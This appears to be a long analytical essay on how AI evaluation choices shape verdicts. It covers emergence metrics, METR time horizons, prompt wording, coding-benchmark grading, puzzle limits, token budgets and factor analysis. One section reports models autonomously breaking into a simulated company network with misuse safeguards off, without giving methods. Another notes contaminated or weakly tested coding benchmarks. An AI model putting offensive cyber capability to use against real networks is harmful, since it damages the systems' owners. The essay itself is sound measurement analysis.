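In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found thresholds that remained even when they used continuous metrics. They compared models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text, instead of by size. Models with the same loss performed the same on various tasks even if their sizes and amounts of training data differed, provided that the text corpus and architecture were the same. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a specific level, though the improvement after that point could still be gradual.

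The most detailed reply concerns luck in training. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell a jump caused by size from one caused by the random starting point, or seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly hadn't. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful networks generally rose gradually. A researcher who trained one network per size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

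To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure. The groups remained. This measure still depends on the weakest part of an answer, much as exact match does, but in a second experiment they used ordinary log-likelihood. They took a model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its final layers with random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the retrained models scored near zero. With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing, and the split appeared in the log-likelihoods too. With more than 20%, they all performed around chance or better.

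The models that scored near zero in this second experiment had failed to learn the multiple-choice format. The sudden improvement was therefore in giving an answer in the required form, which is weak evidence about whether knowledge of law or history can also appear suddenly. The addition experiment is better evidence of a real discontinuity, because one-layer networks never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide Zhao and colleagues made them. But those networks were tiny, and the task was artificial.

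Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that the argument over metrics misses what emergence is. Havlík takes emergence to mean that a network has capacities that come from the interaction of its parts and that no part has alone. That may be right, but such a capacity could still grow gradually, so this definition doesn't help us interpret a jump in a score.

I think the central point of Schaeffer and colleagues holds up, but not in its most general form. A leap in an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence of a leap in competence, and a score of zero gives almost no information about how close a system is to succeeding. But better metrics don't remove every discontinuity, and they don't by themselves make abilities predictable. Wei and colleagues could see the loss falling steadily but still couldn't say when accuracy would rise.

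Exact match is the right metric for some uses. A bank transfer is useless if even one of the ten digits in the account number is wrong, so someone who wants to automate transfers should care about the exact-match score. For them, the rise from 0.11 to 0.90 is a real change in what the system can be used for. Someone who wants to forecast how the next model will perform should look at per-digit accuracy instead.

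### Time horizons and the choice of success rate

A pass mark has its most visible effect on time horizons, which measure AI by the length of task it can complete. The best-known ones come from METR, a research nonprofit that describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

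Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a precise definition. Let p(t) be the probability that a system succeeds on a task that takes people time t, and assume that p falls as t rises. The system's time horizon at success rate q is the t for which p(t) = q. To estimate it, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

logit p(t) = α − β log₂ t, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

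This is the item response curve with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If t is in minutes, α measures how well the system does on one-minute tasks, and β measures how fast its chances fall each time the length doubles. Setting p(t) equal to q and solving for t gives

log₂(horizon) = (α − logit q) / β

The logit of 50% is 0 and the logit of 80% is ln 4, or 1.386. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(α/β), and the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.386/β).

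If every system has the same slope β, this factor is the same for all of them. With β = 0.6 it is about 5, so horizons of 5, 10 and 20 hours at 50% become 1, 2 and 4 hours at 80%. The ranking and the doubling time stay the same, but systems reach any given horizon log₂ 5, or about 2.3, doublings later. If horizons double every four months, a system that can do a day's work 80% of the time arrives about nine months after one that can do it half the time. With the same β, the horizon is about 13 times shorter at 90% than at 50%, and about 200 times shorter at 99%.

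If each system has its own slope, changing the pass mark can reverse the ranking. A system with α = 3 and β = 0.5 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of 9 minutes. A system with α = 5 and β = 1 has horizons of 32 and 12 minutes. The first looks twice as capable at 50% but somewhat less capable at 80%. Their curves cross at 16 minutes, where both succeed 73% of the time, so the system with the steeper curve ranks higher at any pass mark above 73%.

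Such reversals occur in practice. According to figures that tdko posted in August 2025, when METR had just measured GPT-5, Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than o3, at 1 hour 50 minutes compared with 1 hour 32 minutes. At the 80% pass mark, o3 was ahead of Grok 4 and shared the pre-GPT-5 record of 20 minutes with Claude 4 Opus.

A change in ranking like this between 50% and 80% is weak evidence that one system is more reliable than the other, because much of the apparent difference between their slopes is probably noise. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted several kinds of curve to the remaining results and used them to predict the missing ones. The curves that gave all systems the same slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with different scoring rules, and the single slope did best on 11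 of 12.

### What a 50% success rate means

A 50% horizon of two hours might mean that the system can do half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance on each one. According to METR, the truth lies in between. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across all the systems. Of the sets of repeated attempts, 83% were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and the success rate depended only on the task's length.

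What a user can do about a low success rate depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. If the system has an even chance on every task, four independent attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time, and the failures would matter little to a user who could check the results. But if the system fails a third of the tasks every time, rerunning it can't raise the success rate much above two thirds. The user then needs to know which tasks those are, and the horizon doesn't identify them.

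If each minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, as in the exact-match formula, success on a task of t minutes would be sᵗ, where s is the chance of getting through one minute without such a mistake. The 80% horizon would then always be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). That makes the 50% horizon about 3 times as long as the 80% horizon, whereas the single-slope curve with β = 0.6 makes it 5 times as long. The wider gap suggests that long tasks are not just longer chains of equally risky steps. Tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, and the curve averages over those differences.

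### Where human time stops tracking difficulty

All these calculations assume that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the equation with a flexible curve:

logit p(t) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. It is the same for every system and never decreases as human time increases, but the data otherwise determine its shape. A second model also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

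The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for an AI system than one that takes a few minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

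To see why, suppose (with invented numbers) that f rises by only half a unit between 2 and 30 minutes and by one unit per doubling everywhere else. A half-unit improvement could lengthen a horizon from 2 minutes to 30 in this flat stretch, but would lengthen it by only a factor of 1.4 elsewhere. Small errors in the data can also shift a horizon in the flat stretch a lot. The result about pass marks no longer holds either. As long as f rises and all systems share a slope, raising the pass mark from 50% to 80% can't change the ranking, but it shortens some horizons by far more than others, depending on whether the flat stretch lies between a system's 50% and 80% horizons.

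The new curves predicted held-out results better than the single-slope line on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the critique changes the earlier part of the chart more than the recent part. In particular, the step from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one seems to have been quite small.

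Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's α, its estimated ability without conversion into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of ability on this set of tasks even where they are a poor measure of how long a task the system can handle. I find this reassuring about comparisons between systems, but it undermines the chart's main attraction, which is that its units are supposed to be meaningful to people who don't know item response theory.

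The straight parts of the curve may not continue. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect tasks longer than those in the suite to follow the same line, and a model that assumes a straight line can't detect a new flat or steep stretch.

### METR's figures and their limits

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon in METR's research note, at 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. The two differ by a factor of about 10 because METR gives each system its own slope, and this one was shallow. With a single slope for all systems, the horizons would be roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes, a factor of about 5.

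The shallow slope came partly from failures on easy tasks. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR demonstrated this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Because the altered results are strictly better than the real ones, this fall shows that the 50% horizon is not measuring capability properly at that end of the scale.

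Other reasonable choices matter as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of public optimisation tasks. The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that researchers' guesses, which it uses where it has no valid human times, mostly fall within a factor of 4. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure and notes that few tasks in the suite are still hard for the best models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

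The growth rate of the horizons is much more robust than the horizon estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, but the long-run doubling time barely changed, from 195.8 days to 196.5. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data therefore support "horizons on these tasks have doubled about every six or seven months since 2019" much better than "this model can do twelve-hour tasks".

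METR warns against reading a horizon as the length of job that AI can take over. Its human testers came to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the project might need far less time. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI agents do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the result as a whole. The lack of a 99% horizon is a serious gap for anyone considering work in which one failure in five is unacceptable. METR doesn't publish one because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

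In METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming more difficult to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The headline gives no success rate. If the figure is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, an 80% horizon a fifth as long would be a single working day. The test conditions matter even more than the pass mark. On a different set of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the same model's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning.

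The update also includes work that no program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are real weaknesses, but "none useful" is an all-or-nothing score. The count would be zero whether the designs were hopeless or each had one flaw that a better model will soon avoid.

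## How wording, grading, tools and effort change the verdict

Metrics and pass marks apply to answers a system has already given. Testers also decide how to phrase the question, which answers to accept, and what tools and how much effort the system can use. If they change one of these choices at a time and keep the claimed capability the same, they can see which ones the verdict depends on.

### Wording

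Early studies found that trivial changes to a prompt could change scores substantially. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and in the most extreme case the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by 76 points. Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other model led by at least two points under a different layout 14% of the time.

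In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions on 39 tasks. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), their study covered 20 models and more than 6.5 million test instances, and paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their rankings.

However, Mizrahi and colleagues gave credit only for an exact string match on the tasks they took from BIG-bench, so a model that wrote "The answer is B" instead of "B" could be marked wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings each and scored most of the answers in two ways. One used the usual automatic rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the options or searching the output for a fixed pattern. The other used a second language model to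 judge whether an answer meant the same as the correct one.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings when automatic rules graded the answers. The standard deviation was 28 points under those rules and half a point with the judge. For the four open models, switching to the judge raised the average rank correlation between wordings from 0.30 to 0.92. The automatic rules did as well as the judge on a mathematics benchmark where they could recognise equivalent expressions, so the problem was their rigidity.

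Hua and colleagues also had human annotators mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. The mark was the same every time on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that wording matters little, which is true of the average score because gains and losses cancel out. But at least one wording changed the mark on nearly half the GPQA questions, so a single wording is a poor guide to whether a model can answer a particular question.

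More recent models are still sensitive, mainly to untidy text. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from the second half of 2025, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging word-level change, such as adding typos or running words together, lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 9.3 points and Opus 4.5's by 6.5. The most damaging paraphrase lowered their scores by 5.7 and 0.4 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look more fragile than it is in normal use. But reasoning may not help much, since Opus 4.5 still lost 2.4 points from three word-level changes when allowed to reason, compared with 2.8 without reasoning.

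Romanou and colleagues also separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions. Let Y be 1 when an answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Across all questions and wordings,

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) measures how much the success rate differs between questions, and V(prompt) measures how much the result on the same question varies with its wording. Suppose one model always gets the same half of the questions right, while another gets each question right under half of its wordings. Both score 50% and have a total variance of 0.25, which is all V(item) for the first model and all V(prompt) for the second. The first model has definite gaps in its knowledge, while a verdict on the second depends entirely on how testers word the questions.

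Variation due to prompt wording, V(prompt), was about half of the total for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once, so ordinary randomness is counted as an effect of wording. A single change to the prompt also altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases, though this includes swaps between nearly tied models. Wording matters most when a model is close to a pass mark. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) repeated pass-or-fail verdicts on small models under four wordings, and warns against relying on a single prompt in such cases.

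### Passing the tests or getting the code merged

Grading has an even larger effect in programming, where a change to a program can work without being good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The system gets the code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and it succeeds if its change passes hidden tests.

OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that the hidden tests reject correct work. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function name, "get_annotation", that the problem description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one bug but the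 tests checked for three.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements would score around 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. On this evidence alone, the leading models might have been solving nearly every fair problem.

The second reason is that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which inflates scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the model, in its written reasoning, recalled from the software's release notes. Bad tests lower scores, so the total doesn't show how large either effect is.

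OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, models scoring 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones, which was possible because some tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

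METR (2026) kept the code fixed and changed only the grader. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the SWE-bench projects and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted rate was still on average 24 percentage points below the score from the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

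The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes are more informative than the gap. Some changes were clumsy or ignored the project's conventions but may still have fixed the bug. Others passed the tests even though they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review.

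Cognition, which makes coding agents, built a benchmark around the maintainer's standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented it in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines hidden tests with a rubric that maintainers wrote, covering things like style and damage to existing functions. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset. By November, Anthropic was reporting 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the second version, FrontierCode 2.0.

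FrontierCode has harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified as well as stricter grading, so the gap between that 13.4% and the 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't isolate the effect of grading. METR's comparison is much better evidence of that effect. The rise to 49.1% isn't a clean measure of progress either, because the benchmark changed between the two scores. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) is more misleading, with the headline that 86.6% of AI-written changes fail to meet the standard for merging. That figure is one model's failure rate on tasks that Cognition had selected for difficulty.

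### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Limits on a task can lead people to opposite verdicts from the same results. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They tested the models on four puzzles that they could make gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

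The models did well on small puzzles but scored zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning, and many commentators took the results as proof that the models couldn't reason at all.

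Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Some of the larger puzzles needed more output than the models could produce. A 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, and the limit was 64,000. River-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, yet the models got zero for failing to solve them. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. Lawsen later said the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct.

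These objections don't account for all the failures. The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, or around 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, but models were already failing at about that size. One model also failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for the Hanoi moves a few at a time, and the models still had trouble at around eight disks. But they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had solutions.

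All-or-nothing scoring can also affect the verdict here. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right, with independent mistakes, has a 36% chance of completing the ten-disk puzzle. At 99%, its chance is about 1 in 30,000. Scores can therefore collapse to zero even when individual moves are quite accurate, though this doesn't explain why the models reduced their effort as the puzzles grew.

Most of the disagreement was about which capability the puzzles tested. Writing the program shows that a model can state the procedure, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so memory might be enough. Listing a thousand moves tests whether a model can carry out a procedure for a long time without error. The models of early 2025 were much better at writing the program than at listing the moves. The question "Can they reason?" covered both abilities, and each side cited the one that supported its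 answer.

### Tools, tokens and retries

Testers usually cap the tokens, time or money that a system may spend on a task, and a low cap can make a system seem unable to do a task that it could do with a higher one. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes tests of hacking skill that the institute ran with the security company Irregular. Older models had usually stopped improving early, so a larger budget helped them little. Models from November 2025 onwards benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

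Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If a safety rule set a threshold of 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, but a tester who stopped at 2 million would report that it was far below the threshold. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average.

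Testers can also spend the same tokens on retries. In that example, 25 attempts at 2 million tokens use as much as one attempt at 50 million. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, far better than 30%. As with time horizons, though, retries add little if the model fails the same tasks every time. Testers therefore need to report results for each task as well as the average.

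More effort doesn't always help. Claude Fable 5.2 did worse on FrontierCode at its highest effort setting than at the one below. The institute says METR's results suggest that some software tasks don't benefit from very large budgets the way hacking tasks do. It also proposes measuring cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure should fall at first as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway.

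The effect of the harness, the software around the model, is harder to isolate. The institute gave its models a tool for compressing their history so that they could keep working, and it can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the tool rather than the models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026, so a rise in scores across that date could come from the upgrade. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of customer-service agents in which success rates differed by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer.

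### A cyber verdict and its conditions

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing hacking ability. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in, and the models had no human help. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

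Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions on its verdict. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access from the start. Under these conditions, the model succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78%. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they provide much less evidence about how often the model would succeed on others.

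Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reaches a more limited verdict, concluding that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two organisations used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened", so both verdicts can be right. Irregular's scores also suggest that the absence of defenders matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

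### Faulty tests and different capabilities

When a change in test conditions affects a score, it helps to ask whether the same change would cause problems for someone who clearly has the capability. A good programmer could fail a coding test by giving a function a sensible name that differs from the one used in the hidden tests. In that case, the test needs fixing and the capability claim can stand. A test is also faulty if someone without the capability can pass it. Caban cites a benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

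A good programmer might also write a working fix in a style that a project's maintainers dislike. Both graders may be working correctly in that case. Fixing bugs and writing code that a particular project will accept are different capabilities, and evaluators have to specify which one their verdict covers. The same goes for knowing how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and executing a thousand moves without a mistake.

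A test is at fault if its marking rule misreads an answer because of the answer's format. Typos are a less clear case. When a misspelling in the question changes the model's answer, the score on clean questions may still be accurate, but it supports a claim only about clean questions. A buyer whose customers type carelessly needs a score on misspelled questions.

The three conditions on the cyber verdict call for different responses. The extra access was a flaw that the institute could correct before running the test again. Adding defenders would test an additional ability, breaking in without getting caught, so a failure there would not overturn the existing result. Turning the safeguards back on would mainly test what OpenAI's customers can get the model to do, which is the right way to judge the public product but not what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

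## How many separate abilities benchmark scores reveal

Fixing a bug and writing code that maintainers will accept are different capabilities, but a model might rely on the same underlying ability for both. One way to test this is to check whether models that are better at one are also better at the other. Factor analysis extends this to many tests at once by identifying a few factors that could explain the correlations between their scores. Researchers have applied it to language models since 2023 and have found between one and eight factors.

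### The factor model

Analysts first rescale every test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then assume that the scores have the form

x = Λf + ε

Here x is the list of one AI model's test scores, f is the list of its levels on the factors, Λ is a table of loadings, and ε is whatever the factors leave unexplained on each test. A loading is the number of standard deviations by which a test score rises when a factor rises by one. Analysts observe only x, but they can estimate the loadings because any set of loadings implies particular correlations between tests. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between tests i and j is

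rᵢⱼ = Σ λᵢ꜀ λⱼ꜀

where the sum runs over the factors c. With a single factor, for example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The sum of a test's squared loadings is its communality, the share of its variance that the factors explain. The test with a loading of 0.9 has a communality of 0.81, and the other 19% of its variance is random error or something that only this test measures.

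Suppose that five mathematics tests and five reading tests correlate at 0.8 within each subject and at 0.6 between subjects. Several sets of loadings reproduce these correlations exactly (the figures here are rounded):

| Description | Loadings | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a contrast | 0.84 on the first for every test; 0.32 on the second for mathematics, −0.32 for reading | 0 |
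| Two unrelated abilities | 0.82 on the test's own subject, 0.37 on the other | 0 |
| Two related abilities | 0.89 on the test's own subject, 0 on the other | 0.75 |
| A general factor and two narrower ones | 0.77 on the general factor, 0.45 on the test's own subject | 0 |

The first three descriptions are rotations of each other. The factors are like the axes of a map, and turning the axes changes every town's coordinates without moving the towns. Analysts usually pick the rotation in which each test loads heavily on as few factors as possible, because those factors are the easiest to name. An oblique rotation, as in the third row, also lets the factors correlate. The fourth row is a bifactor structure, with three factors instead of two. The scores alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether these models have two abilities that tend to go together or one general ability and two narrower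 ones.

### General and separate abilities in people

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study human intelligence. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, g, to explain this pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) cites average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 between human tests, with g accounting for 40 to 50% of the variance. In the 1930s, Louis Thurstone objected that a single factor hides useful information, and divided intelligence into separate abilities such as verbal comprehension and spatial reasoning. Tests of those abilities also correlate with each other, so many later theories, including the Cattell–Horn–Carroll taxonomy, have both a general factor and separate abilities below it.

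Other psychologists denied that the correlations need a common cause. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent mental elements, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are thousands of elements and each test uses a random 60% of them. Any two tests then share about 60% of their elements, so their scores correlate at about 0.6. Factor analysis of ten such tests would find a single factor on which every test loads at 0.77, even though the example contains no general ability.

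Two theories from this century support a similar conclusion for different reasons. According to mutualism, abilities start out independent but help each other develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. In process overlap theory, different tests use some of the same mental processes, such as those that control attention. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, which is a statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. Under Thomson's theory, mutualism and process overlap theory, psychometric g exists but psychological g does not.

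### Rules for counting factors

To decide how many factors to keep, analysts usually look at the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one direction in the space of scores, and together they add up to the number of tests. For the ten mathematics and reading tests, the largest comes from adding up all the scores:

1 + 4 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 7.2

The second comes from the difference between mathematics and reading:

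1 + 4 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.6 = 1.2

The other eight come from differences within a subject, and each is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that the factor explains more variance than a single test does. In the example, it keeps two. Another common rule keeps enough factors to explain a set share of the variance, such as 85%. The first two explain 84%, so this rule adds a third, even though the third eigenvalue is no different from the seven after it.

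Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, compares each eigenvalue with those from random tables of the same size. It keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than the random ones, usually at their 95th percentile. The cut-off is higher for small samples because they contain larger chance correlations. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the method to 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each of which is an AI model at a particular effort setting. The cut-off for the second eigenvalue was 1.57. With a sample of about that size, the second factor in the example would fail, and parallel analysis would keep only one. Chance correlations shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an eigenvalue of 1.2 would need several hundred models to pass.

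The same ten tests can therefore have one, two or three factors depending on the rule. Parallel analysis is the best justified of the three rules, but Ilić and Gignac cite a finding that it gives the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time. It also makes a second factor very hard to detect when the first is strong. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven, an average of 0.22 each. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, four times that average, but to pass the cut-off it would have had to reach 1.57, or 64% of what the first factor left over. A one-factor result from parallel analysis is therefore good evidence of a dominant factor but only weak evidence against others.

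### Counts from one to eight

Several research groups have counted factors in the scores of language models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used results from HELM, a broad suite of language tasks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used scores from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as did Ilić and Gignac. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built their own leaderboard for *From Benchmarks to Skills*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores published by the company Artificial Analysis. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models text versions of psychological tests, such as repeating a string of digits backwards.

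| Study | AI models | Tests | Method of choosing the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, which weighs fit against simplicity | 3, correlated |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then a bifactor structure | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
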